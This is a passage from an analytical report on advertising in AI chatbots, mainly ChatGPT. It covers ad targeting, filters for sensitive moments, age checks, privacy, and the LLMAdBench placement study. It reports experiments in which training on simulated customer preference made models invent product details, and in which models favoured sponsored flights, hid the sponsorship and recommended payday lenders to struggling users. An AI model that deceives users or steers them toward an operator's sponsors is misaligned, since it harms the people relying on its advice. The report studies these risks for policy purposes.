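4. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the customers would think of each pitch.

The model had instructions to stay truthful throughout, but the simulated customers couldn't check whether a pitch was true. If an invented detail made a product more appealing, the training would reward it just as it rewarded clear writing. For example, one Amazon listing for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After the first kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after the second it said the case was made of soft, flexible silicone.

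El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
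| Llama, pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 1.27% |

The 14% rise is therefore from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so if each product got one pitch, the difference is three or four pitches. Qwen's pitches also became more misleading while barely selling better, which doesn't fit the idea that the model gained sales by being less honest.

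The results across all three tasks are more convincing than the sales figures alone. El and Zou used the same training on election messages and social media posts, and some kind of harmful content increased in nearly every comparison. The main exception was that Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so what the model learned from simulated customers carried over to real ones.

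A chatbot company could create the same pressure by training its assistant on clicks or purchases. No one would need to write an instruction to deceive, and an auditor who read the system prompt would find nothing wrong. If hundreds of millions of people used the assistant, even a small increase in misleading claims would affect many of them. Keeping ad income out of the assistant's training would remove this pressure, though a company could still train it to please users in other ways that reward exaggeration.

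### Is the model or the operator at fault?

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog's response to the flight test, argues that the models were just following instructions, and that this is good for safety. It also points out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one, since a wealthy traveller may prefer to pay more for Emirates than fly with British Airways. That could justify some of the more expensive recommendations, but the sponsor was as likely to be the worse airline as the better one.

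There is a good case for models that obey the businesses using them. An airline's own chatbot should be able to sell only that airline's tickets, and few companies would want a model that sent customers to a competitor whenever the competitor's tickets were cheaper. Customers know that the chatbot belongs to the airline. They are less likely to know that a booking site offering to help them find a flight has told its assistant to favour three airlines. The booking site is responsible for that instruction and for hiding it.

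But the operator's instruction doesn't explain why models recommended payday loans. It asked them to promote lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit, so a model could follow it without ever mentioning one. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned them. The other models recommended a payday lender to someone who couldn't afford insulin, which was poor judgment about what would help, and the companies that trained them are responsible for that.

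Wu and colleagues also tested an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsor's flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in some cases over 90% of the time. A website that added this instruction to protect its customers could have unknowingly made its assistant favour the sponsor more.

Wu and colleagues conclude that both websites and the companies that supply the models should answer for how the websites' chatbots behave. This seems right because each controls something the other doesn't. The website decides what instructions to give the model and can test it before customers use it. The developer decides how the model behaves when instructions are vague and which instructions it should refuse.

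Operators can also withhold information about sponsors from the model, as OpenAI says it does by default in ChatGPT, so that they don't have to rely on the model not to favour them. The flight test is therefore better evidence about shopping and travel assistants whose operators give them this information than about ChatGPT's current ads.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) attributes the problem to who controls the assistant. It expects most early AI agents, assistants that can act on a user's behalf, to be "platform agents" that follow a company's business logic. It proposes "agent advocates" instead, which would serve the user without obligations to a platform and could run on the user's own computer. An obedient model would then benefit the user, because the user would give the orders. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* would accept either an agent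 that works for the user or one that discloses that it works for a corporation.

Disclosing sponsorship may not be enough once agents buy things themselves. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes a travel agent that compares prices across booking sites and pays with the user's stored card details. Someone who let such an agent book the whole trip might never see the $600 flight, and might learn only after paying that the $1,350 one came from a sponsor.

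## Who could be harmed, and how?

Ads in a chatbot could harm people in five main ways. Someone might buy a product that is bad for them, or see an ad at a moment when they are easy to exploit. The operator might use intimate conversations to choose ads, and people who know this might stop sharing details the assistant needs to help them. Ads also give the operator a reason to keep people talking. Experiments show fairly clearly that a chatbot can lead people to worse purchases when sponsors influence its answers. The evidence for the other harms is mostly indirect and comes from surveys, tests of ChatGPT's other safeguards and the history of social media.

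### Who sees the most ads

In the first detailed study of ChatGPT's ads, accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa presented the analysis for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

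The researchers created 91 fake accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial and ethnic make-ups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly one ad for every 35 conversations.

The odds of getting an ad fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 in a neighbourhood's median household income. At that rate, if accounts from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 saw ads in 4% of conversations, accounts from a $100,000 neighbourhood would see them in about 1.5%. The researchers found no significant link between race and ads, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

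The study can't explain the income gap. The fake accounts may have had different kinds of conversations, or the ad system may have assigned users different commercial values. Advertisers may also have targeted particular places. OpenAI now offers location targeting, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, so an advertiser could reach mostly poorer people without selecting them by income. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok with 24 accounts, used phone price as a stand-in for income. Cheaper phones also tended to get more ads, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

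If the gap is real, the people who see the most ads are also the least able to afford an ad-free plan or to recover from a bad purchase.

Most of the ads in the study were for consumer goods, and retailers and information companies together placed about 57% of them. Marketing firms have found ads much more often, because they test prompts that interest advertisers. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, Deda (2026) analysed 50,006 commercial prompts for the marketing software company SE Ranking. About 26% of them produced an ad, compared with 29% in the company's earlier test of Google's AI Mode, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. In *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, Southern (2026) reported a rate of 47% for video gaming chats among Americans using desktop computers. Many people who chat about video games are teenagers, so this higher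 rate makes age checks more important.

### Bad purchases

ChatGPT ranks ads by both relevance and how much advertisers bid. A relevant product can still be overpriced, unsafe or useless to the person who sees the ad, and a company with a large profit margin can afford to bid more.

The best evidence of harm comes from studies of chatbots that steer people within their answers. Zac and Gal's participants spent over €1 more on clothes that were rated no better, and most models in Wu and colleagues' tests recommended payday lenders to people in financial trouble. ChatGPT's ads are probably less dangerous because they are separate from its answers, and sponsored e-books sold little better when a chatbot only listed them first. Few people buy anything after clicking on an ad in ChatGPT, so few can have made a bad purchase that way.

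The greater danger may come from a small number of dishonest advertisers. In February OpenAI promised protections against scams and misleading ads, but it has since opened its ad system to businesses of every size. If one in a thousand of its 100,000 advertisers were dishonest, there would be 100 dishonest advertisers. Raffaele Ciriello, an information systems lecturer, points out in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that Meta kept earning money from scam ads after people had warned it about them. His example shows that a large ad business can tolerate fraud, though it doesn't show that OpenAI does.

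### Vulnerable moments

People who are grieving, frightened or short of money may take the first offer of relief without comparing alternatives, so an ad that would be harmless on another day can harm them. Ciriello imagined someone who asks how to wind down after a stressful day and gets an ad for alcohol delivery. He wrote this in January, before OpenAI published its advertising categories, but his wider point that people often have such conversations without mentioning a health problem still applies.

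OpenAI's filter for sensitive situations could miss people who don't say they are in one. Suppose a man whose wife died two weeks ago asks ChatGPT for easy dinners for one. If he doesn't mention her, he may get an ad for a dating service. If he writes "it's just me now", that hints at his loss, but a student who has just moved out of a shared flat could write the same words.

Deda's data suggest that ChatGPT still makes fairly basic mistakes in identifying a conversation's topic. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that 14.35% of the ads had no connection to the topic of the prompt, with the share above 50% for prompts about relationships and for those about news and politics. An irrelevant ad is usually just a nuisance, and these ads don't prove that OpenAI broke its rule on politics, because someone asking for the best newspaper subscription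 isn't having a political conversation. A broad ad campaign could also cause a mismatch even if the system identified the prompt's topic correctly. Still, a system that often fails to match ads to relationship questions may also fail to recognise when one comes from someone in distress.

Testers have documented more serious failures in another of ChatGPT's safeguards, which should alert parents when a teenager's conversation becomes dangerous. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that no parent got an alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes talking about hurting herself without triggering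 an alert. Other conversations lasted up to an hour and also triggered no alert.

These tests give only indirect evidence about ads. ChatGPT could have recognised the danger and still not sent an alert, since wrongly alerting a parent does more harm than wrongly withholding an ad. But the testers' statements were far more explicit than the widower's request for recipes. If ChatGPT failed to recognise the danger, an ad filter built in a similar way would miss many subtler cases.

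### A small error rate

OpenAI doesn't give error rates for its filters on its help page, but even a low rate could affect many conversations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose users who can see ads have a billion conversations a week, and 2% of these, or 20 million, involve a sensitive situation. If the filters miss 1% of those, they treat 200,000 sensitive conversations a week as ordinary ones.

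The number of misplaced ads depends on how often ordinary conversations carry ads. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* reports a rate of about 3%. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, from the marketing company Evertune, reports about 13%, based on over 401,000 prompts from May and June, but it covers only categories that Evertune tracks for brands.

| Sensitive conversations the filter misses | Misplaced ads a week if 3% of conversations carry ads | Misplaced ads a week if 13% do |
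|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 2,600 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 26,000 |
| 5% | 30,000 | 130,000 |

If OpenAI's filter missed 1% of sensitive situations, thousands of people a week would see an ad when they were least able to judge it. OpenAI could still truthfully report that the filter missed a sensitive situation in only 0.02% of all conversations.

Most of these ads would do no harm. A grieving man can ignore an ad for hot sauce as easily as anyone else. But the filter's misses wouldn't be spread evenly across users. It could miss someone who always talks about their troubles indirectly every time, and you couldn't see that from an average error rate.

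Non-maleficence requires the operator to consider the worst of these cases, even if most users like the ads they see. If a thousand ad views earn about $17, blocking a thousand harmless ads to prevent one dangerous placement would cost OpenAI only that much. It therefore has little financial reason to wait until it is fairly sure a conversation is sensitive before removing the ad.

### Children and teenagers

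OpenAI's ban on ads for under-18s depends on how well the company can predict the real age of users who lie about it. Suppose a fifteen-year-old signs up with a false age and uses ChatGPT in the evenings to ask about headphones, exercise and part-time jobs. His activity looks much like a young adult's, so ChatGPT may show him ads meant for adults and, if personalisation is on, use his past chats to choose them. If the age check missed 5% of teenagers who gave a false age, 50,000 of every million would see ads. A teenager using a parent's account would be even harder to detect.

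*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August OpenAI has been giving a stricter version of ChatGPT to every user under 18 it can detect. A teenager it doesn't detect could get both the ads and the adult version. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s, though some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. The published findings concern the teen version's behaviour, so they don't show how often teenagers see ads.

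A rule against ads for minors can also miss other kinds of promotion. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit of TikTok using six automated accounts. The accounts posing as minors saw fewer ads than those posing as adults, but the ads they saw were poorly disclosed and closely matched their interests. Six accounts are too few to show how common this is. ChatGPT has no influencers, but if it ever introduced paid recommendations in its answers, a rule that covered only the ad boxes below those answers would miss them.

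### Which data select the ads

OpenAI targets ads differently in the United States and Europe. In February, it said that it matches ads in the United States to the topic of a conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. Help Net Security reported in late August that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats played no part in choosing ads in Europe. This matches a notice that OpenAI emailed to European users on 15 August, which PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) describes in detail.

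| Market and setting | What ChatGPT can use to choose an ad |
|---|---|
| United States and other markets with personalised ads, personalisation on | The current chat, general location and language, reactions to earlier ads, and past chats and memory unless the user turns these off |
| The same markets, personalisation off | The current chat, general location and language |
| United Kingdom | Limited information such as the current chat and location; past chats, memory, ad history and advertisers' data only if the user consents |
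| European Economic Area and Switzerland | The current topic, general location and device type; OpenAI says it will ask users to opt in before it personalises ads |
| Temporary Chats, all markets | Nothing, because they carry no ads |

In the United States, users have to find a setting to stop ChatGPT from using their past chats for ads, but in Europe OpenAI needs their agreement first. Many people never change a default, so the same person would probably have much more of their history used for ads in Chicago than in Paris. The British rule comes from a privacy policy reported by Digiday, and the rule for the European Economic Area was still on OpenAI's help page in late October.

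Advertisers can also use their own data to target ChatGPT users. When Cox (2026) bought ads for the news site 404 Media, as described in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, he could upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI would look for matching users. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to target the people on a list. With fewer matches, it can only exclude those people from seeing its ads. OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours.

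Such lists are common in online advertising, and the minimum size makes it hard to single out one person. But an advertiser can combine a list with hints about the kinds of conversation where it wants its ads to appear. A lender could upload the addresses of everyone who had asked it for a quote, then target chats about household bills. It wouldn't see any of the chats, but its ads could reach people it already knew about while they were worrying about money.

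### Intimate conversations

Using a conversation to choose an ad can harm someone even if no advertiser reads the conversation. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT about divorce on Monday. On Friday she asks for a recipe with her husband beside her, and a divorce lawyer's ad appears below the answer. OpenAI's filters might prevent this, but OpenAI allows licensed lawyers to advertise in the United States, and personalised ads can draw on past chats. An ad based only on Friday's conversation couldn't reveal what she had asked on Monday.

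OpenAI openly uses conversations to choose ads, but it is much less clear how often this causes embarrassment, danger or lasting distress. Cox suggests that many users assume their prompts are private, which would make an ad based on them more of a shock, but he didn't survey users.

Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether the system had used sensitive information. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that OpenAI's own system writes the queries it matches ads to, and that advertisers can't see those queries. This protects users' privacy, but an advertiser whose ads appeared beside conversations about debt or illness might never know.

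European auditors already face this problem on social media. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) explains that an ad system can infer these things from ordinary data. YouTube's auditors relied on advertisers having no option to choose a sensitive category. Meta's auditors, from the accounting firm EY, pointed to advertisers' contractual responsibility for their own data. Neither check would reveal what the platform's own system had inferred about a user. A chatbot has even more information to draw on, since people explain their circumstances to it in full sentences.

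### People who hold back

The fourth harm can affect people who never see a bad ad. Like the host who stops mentioning a guest's nut allergy, someone asking about a new medicine might leave out an existing prescription and could then miss a warning about taking both.

The evidence is fairly weak because it comes mainly from what people told Zappi they would do. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how much people disclose with and without ads, but they would need to measure disclosure without reading private chats themselves.

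Withholding personal information also weakens OpenAI's safeguard. Its filter keeps ads away from people who reveal serious financial hardship, so if someone hides their debts to avoid loan ads, the filter is less likely to block those ads. People who distrust the system most may therefore be the least protected. An operator could avoid this by showing no ads in any conversation about borrowing, whatever the user had disclosed.

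### Pressure to keep people talking

Each additional reply gives ChatGPT another place to show an ad. An operator could get more replies by making its assistant more useful, but also by making it flatter people, ask unnecessary questions or seem hurt when they want to leave. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post from the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, warns that advertisers could become a second group of customers with more money than users, and that developers would then stop working mainly for users.

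Ads give chatbot operators an incentive to prolong conversations, but at present it may be small. If one reply in eight carries an ad and a thousand ad views earn $17, a thousand extra replies bring in about $2. If generating those replies costs more than that, longer conversations lose money unless they have some other benefit. The incentive will grow if computing gets cheaper or ads earn more. It is weaker with subscriptions, because a subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, though the operator still wants the subscriber to renew.

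Payment per purchase could instead encourage short conversations that end in a sale. The assistant might then hurry people who came to talk towards a decision.

There is no direct evidence that ads have made OpenAI break its promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Ciriello's case rests mainly on social media, where targeted advertising led companies to reshape their services to hold people's attention. He cites the "Facebook files", leaked internal documents showing that Meta knew about serious harms from its platforms, including to teenagers' mental health, but resisted changes that threatened its ad income. This is good evidence that a company can put ad revenue ahead of its users' wellbeing, but Meta had depended on ads for years, whereas ads bring in only a small part of OpenAI's revenue.

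Warmth is one of the most likely ways for a chatbot to hold people's attention. In the experiment with flattering chatbots, warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, but people felt just as understood and cared for. Someone who returns for that feeling may see many more ads than someone who wants recipes, even if they doubt the chatbot's motives. OpenAI's version for teenagers uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings, which suggests the company sees some risk in a chatbot that acts too much like a person. Lonely adults could also become attached to such a chatbot. OpenAI's rule against ads near signs of unhealthy dependence should protect some of them, but only if its system detects the dependence.

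### How chatbots differ from search and social media

Much of this is familiar from older kinds of advertising. Google and Facebook also sell ads based on what people search for and click on, let advertisers upload lists of customers, and rely on automated systems to keep ads away from people who shouldn't see them. People have long typed their symptoms and debts into search engines. The failures of social media companies are therefore a reasonable guide to the risks of scams, poor age checks and promises that companies weaken as ad income grows.

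However, people tell chatbots more, and with more context. In Communicate Online's example of holiday advertising, a search may reveal that someone wants a hotel, and social media activity may reveal that they like to travel. A chatbot conversation may reveal their budget, that they are taking their family, that they hate long flights, and which two places they can't decide between. These details could make an ad more helpful, but they also give the ad system more weaknesses to exploit.

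A chatbot can also answer objections. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) compares this to talking to a textbook's author instead of reading the book. It cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials which found AI models about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. That suggests a chatbot would be about as persuasive as a human salesperson, but able to talk to millions of people at once. This evidence applies mainly to embedded ads and to the chats with advertisers that OpenAI has proposed, because an ad in a box below an answer can't respond to the user.

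Ciriello argues that even ads kept separate from a chatbot's answers are likely to be more influential beside personal guidance than in a public feed. Sales so far don't support this for the average user, since online shops earn much less when a visitor comes from a ChatGPT ad than from a Google ad. But that average mostly reflects people asking about everyday things, and it can hide a much stronger effect on a few people who have just told ChatGPT that they are lonely or can't pay the rent.

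## Where should an ad appear, and how should it be labelled?

People prefer a labelled ad to come after the chatbot's answer. If the ad has no label, they prefer it inside the answer, towards the end, where it is hardest to notice. Both findings come from LLMAdBench, a collection of human judgments that Ai and colleagues published in September 2026. It is the most detailed comparison of ad positions so far, but it covers only ads written as sentences, not ads in separate boxes like ChatGPT's.

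### How LLMAdBench works

Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They used software to match each conversation with an ad on a related topic, and kept the chatbot's original answer. A typical ad had 25 words and a typical answer had 194.

The software then placed each ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. For the early and late positions, it picked the two gaps between sentences where the ad would interrupt least. A gap scored well if the ad resembled the sentences on either side more than those sentences resembled each other.

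A small language model, Qwen3-8B, also reworded the ad for each position. In one conversation, a user asks about the Booking app and gets an ad for its competitor Expedia. The version placed after the answer calls Expedia "another travel partner to consider", while the version near the start describes it as a broader option with deals across many destinations. Some preferences could therefore reflect the ad's wording rather than its position.

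Each ad appeared in a version with the word "Sponsored" in front of it and a version with no label. Annotators saw two positions side by side and answered six questions, choosing one version or a tie each time:

- Which reads more smoothly?
- In which is the ad easier to notice?
- Which better preserves the usefulness of the rest of the answer?
- If you had to click on one of the ads, which would it be?
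- Which feels more trustworthy and less manipulative?
- Which do you prefer overall?

Four positions make six possible pairs, so 258 conversations gave 1,548 comparisons with labels and 1,548 without. Each comparison had six questions, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

### From choices to scores

Ai and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a score for each position. The model gives each position a strength, v, and assumes that the chance of one position beating another is its share of their combined strength:

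P(A beats B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

Suppose an ad after the answer beats one before it in 80 of 100 comparisons. The position after the answer is then four times as strong as the one before it (80 to 20). If a late ad beats one before the answer in 75 of 100 comparisons, and an early ad does so in 67, the late and early positions are about three times and twice as strong as the one before the answer. Dividing the strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 by their total gives scores of 0.4 for after the answer, 0.3 for late, 0.2 for early and 0.1 for before the answer. The model would then predict that an ad after the answer beats a late one 57% of the time (4/7).

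Real choices never fit this neatly, so the model finds the scores that best fit all six pairs. The version in LLMAdBench also allows for ties and for any tendency to favour the answer that appears first.

If people didn't care about position, every score would be 0.25. The scores measure only how positions compare with each other. Annotators never compared a labelled ad with an unlabelled one, or either with an answer that had no ad, so a label could make people dislike the ad more in every position without changing any of the scores.

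### What people preferred

| Question | Label | Before | Early | Late | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to notice | No | 0.802 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.136 |
| Easier to notice | Yes | 0.605 | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.091 |
| More likely to click | No | 0.288 | 0.188 | 0.199 | 0.325 |
| More likely to click | Yes | 0.304 | 0.174 | 0.153 | 0.369 |
| More trustworthy | No | 0.117 | 0.230 | 0.374 | 0.279 |
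| More trustworthy | Yes | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.223 | 0.432 |
| Preferred overall | No | 0.132 | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Preferred overall | Yes | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.252 | 0.364 |

People tended to like an ad less where it was easier to see. Excluding ties, they preferred the version with the more noticeable ad 30% of the time when ads were unlabelled and 33% when they were labelled. An ad before the answer was by far the easiest to notice and the least popular, probably because it delays what the user came for. The one exception was that, without labels, an ad after the answer was easier to notice than one early in the answer, but people liked it slightly more.

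The click scores suggest that the conflict between users and the operator, which earns nothing from an ad that nobody sees, may be small if ads have labels. A labelled ad after the answer got the highest scores for both clicks and overall preference, although its lead over an ad before the answer could be due to chance. Overall preference was also a stronger predictor than visibility of which ad people would click.

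The click question has a serious weakness because annotators had to choose an ad to click after reading both answers. Real users can ignore every ad or stop reading before the last line, so an ad after the answer might get fewer clicks in practice than one before it.

Adding a label shifted people's preference from ads placed late in the answer to ads placed at the end. An unlabelled sentence about Expedia can pass for part of the answer, but a labelled one interrupts the answer unless it comes at the end.

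An operator shouldn't choose an ad's position by testing unlabelled ads. People rated the late position as the most trustworthy and least manipulative for an unlabelled ad, but it was also where the ad was hardest to notice. An operator that followed those ratings would end up hiding its ads. If it labelled its ads before testing positions, the same criteria would lead it to put them after the answer.

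Ai and colleagues describe their annotators as 12 students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China, though one of their tables lists about 30 for each version. Either way, the group was small and highly educated. When the researchers randomly split the conversations in half, the scores were nearly the same in both halves, so the results would probably hold for similar conversations, but this doesn't show that they would hold for other people.

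The annotators were also reading strangers' conversations, and they knew that every answer contained an ad. Someone who needs the answer might mind an interruption more. The study didn't follow chatbot users over time, either. After a month of ads in the same place, people might skip them automatically, which would make ads at the end of an answer more pleasant for users and less valuable to advertisers.

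### Can language models stand in for people?

An operator could test thousands of designs cheaply if an LLM judge could predict what people prefer. Ai and colleagues gave the same questions to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models matched the human choice 44% to 48% of the time with labels and 46% to 50% without. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. Some of the errors may come from differences between people, but the researchers don't report how well one annotator's choices would predict another's.

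The judges' inconsistency is harder to excuse. A reliable judge should prefer the same answer when the two are swapped, so that version A becomes version B. Even the most stable model, Grok 4.1, changed its verdict after 24% of swaps, and the average was 31%. The judges did worst on the click question, where they changed about 43% of their verdicts.

The eight judges also often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa averaged about 0.4 across pairs of judges, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Letting all eight vote was no more accurate than using the best judge alone.

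Nearly all the judges preferred the ad after the answer whether or not it was labelled, while people's preference depended on the label. When ads were labelled, the judges agreed with people about the better position but exaggerated how much it mattered. Claude Opus 4.6's scores imply that it would prefer a labelled ad after the answer rather than before 94% of the time, compared with 67% for people. An operator that relied on this judge could give up a lot of income to avoid a position that a third of people preferred.

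Training on the human choices raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 40% to 51% with labels and from 37% to 56% without, putting it ahead of all eight larger models. Without labels, it also became much better at recognising when people had no preference. But it still got almost half of the choices wrong, and its training and test data came from the same group of annotators. A model like this might help an operator narrow down a long list of designs, but people would still have to choose between the best ones.

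### Separating the ad from the answer

LLMAdBench puts ads in the text of the answer, even when they come at the end, whereas ChatGPT puts them in a separate box. The better arguments for the box are practical. User ratings don't provide strong evidence for it, since Zhuang and colleagues tried several ad positions and found none that lowered satisfaction or trust.

An ad in a box is easier to check than one embedded in an answer. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) points out that disclosure rules are harder to enforce when sponsored text is part of a live answer, because the answer depends on the user's question and partly on chance. A regulator could inspect the design of ChatGPT's box once and know what the label looks like for everyone. To check embedded ads, it would have to collect thousands of answers and look for missing labels. Missing labels would be a real risk if the model had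 to write them itself, since the models in the flight test often left out the sponsorship.

An ad box is also easier to remove, because the operator can leave it out for users who refuse ads. A company that had trained its model on sponsored content would have to remove that content from the model, and *Advertising in AI systems* noted in 2025 that practical methods for this were still needed.

Handling ads and answers in separate systems can also keep ads from slowing down the chatbot. EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT can drop an ad that arrives too late, and that a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the reply.

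In its mock-up of the potluck chat, OpenAI tells users in a note with the ad that ads don't influence answers and that chats stay private. This could reassure a host who suspects that someone paid ChatGPT to suggest enchiladas. The host has to trust OpenAI on this, but a company that embeds ads in its answers couldn't honestly include such a note.

### What the label should say

A "Sponsored" label shows users that someone paid, but not what they paid for. That may be enough for an ad in a box below a chatbot's recipes if the advertiser bought only the box. If the advertiser also paid to have the chatbot praise its hot sauce, users need to know that the praise is advertising.

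An experiment with about 1,500 people, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), gives some reason for an ad's label to state the ad's purpose. Participants discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Some saw a label identifying it as AI, some saw a disclosure of its intent to persuade, and others saw neither. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. The AI label added little information, since 98% of people who saw no label also knew they were talking to an AI.

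In the experiment with flattering chatbots, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, more informative wording didn't help in the same way. One banner stayed above the chat and warned people that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". People may respond more to a warning about a chatbot's purpose than to one about its usual behavior. But one experiment was about policy and the other about personal quarrels, so the topic could also explain the difference. Neither tested ads. For a chat with an advertiser, OpenAI could compare "Sponsored" with a line such as "This company's chatbot is trying to sell you something".

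A longer message is also easier to forget or overlook. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% of people shown the AI label remembered it, compared with 79% of those shown the disclosure of intent.

False memories can also make a label look more effective than it is. Almost 30% of participants who had seen no AI label said they had seen one. Suppose 60% of an assistant's users say they noticed the "Sponsored" label, and 30% of users who were never shown one say the same. If everyone who noticed the label says so, and 30% of those who missed it also say they saw it, only about 43% noticed it. An operator therefore needs to ask the same question of some users who were not shown the label.

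A label's position may matter as much as its wording. About half of participants missed Tang and colleagues' label, which came at the end of the response and didn't mark which words were advertising. In LLMAdBench, the label came directly before the ad, so readers knew an ad was coming. No study has directly compared the two designs, but the second is more informative.

### Introducing the ad

Each ad in ChatGPT also comes with a short introduction, which according to EconoTimes is neutral and written by a separate model. Microsoft's "ad voice" in Copilot has a similar purpose.

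Whether an introduction to an ad helps users could depend on its exact wording. "An ad related to Mexican cooking" explains why a bottle of hot sauce has appeared. "You'll need hot sauce for these" is a recommendation to buy it, which a user could easily mistake for the assistant's own advice. In the e-book experiment, what the chatbot wrote about the products influenced people far more than the order of the products did, so an operator should probably check these introductions at least as carefully as the ad's position.

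There is no good evidence yet on whether such introductions make ads more useful or more persuasive. Every ad in LLMAdBench was reworded to fit its surroundings, so its results can't show what effect the rewording had. A cautious operator could introduce every ad with the same sentence, which would be easier to check than a new one each time.

Like the divorce lawyer's ad, an introduction that mentioned an earlier chat could give away a secret. ChatGPT has a safer place for the full explanation, an "About this ad" option in the ad's menu that a user can open in private.

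### Ads during a wait

An ad that appears while ChatGPT makes a picture doesn't interrupt an answer or take up reading time. OpenAI's reason for the format is that it "helps people imagine how products and services could fit into their lives" (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Schwartz found that the line above the ad reads "Here's an ad while we create your image."

That sentence is clearer than "Sponsored" because it states both that this is an ad and why it is there. Users are also less likely to mistake the advertiser's pictures for the one they asked for. The ad itself may be less relevant. One user whom Schwartz quotes got a pet food ad in a conversation that had nothing to do with dogs.

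OpenAI hasn't published evidence on how users react to ads shown while they wait for a picture. Ads before the answer scored low in LLMAdBench, but they pushed the answer further down the page, whereas these ads fill time that the user would spend waiting anyway. The two would be more comparable if these ads made the wait longer. OpenAI now earns money from the wait, so it has slightly less reason to shorten it, although slow image generation also annoys users.

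Users who want to report an ad shown while ChatGPT generates an image have to do so before the image is ready. Afterwards, they can still identify the advertiser from the ad history in ChatGPT's settings. Users on the Free plan can turn off ads, but doing so can also remove image generation.

### Hiding and refusing ads

According to OpenAI's help page, each ad in ChatGPT has a menu with several controls. "Hide ad" dismisses the ad, and "Report ad" also sends it to OpenAI for review. In the settings, users can delete the data OpenAI uses to choose their ads, though OpenAI may keep deleted data for up to 30 days.

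Users could easily mistake turning off personalisation for turning off ads. *Advertising in AI systems* notes that many regulations require companies to let people opt out of targeted advertising. But a chatbot ad based only on the current chat can still be very personal, because the user may have just been talking about a divorce.

OpenAI says that hiding, reporting or clicking on an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But when a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" to find out whether an advertised loan is a bad deal, ChatGPT may refer to that conversation in later chats if the user has that setting on. If ads are personalised, OpenAI can also use past chats to choose future ads, so a sceptical question about one loan could conceivably lead to ads for others.

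Tang and colleagues propose building ad controls into the conversation, which would help people who never open the ad settings menus. The assistant could change these settings on request without access to the ad, so this wouldn't weaken the separation between ads and answers.

Users may also want to refuse one kind of ad rather than all of them. Someone trying to stop borrowing might be happy to see ads for hot sauce but not for personal loans. With the controls described on OpenAI's help page, that person can hide each loan ad after it appears, or give up messages and tools to avoid every ad, but can't block loan ads in advance.

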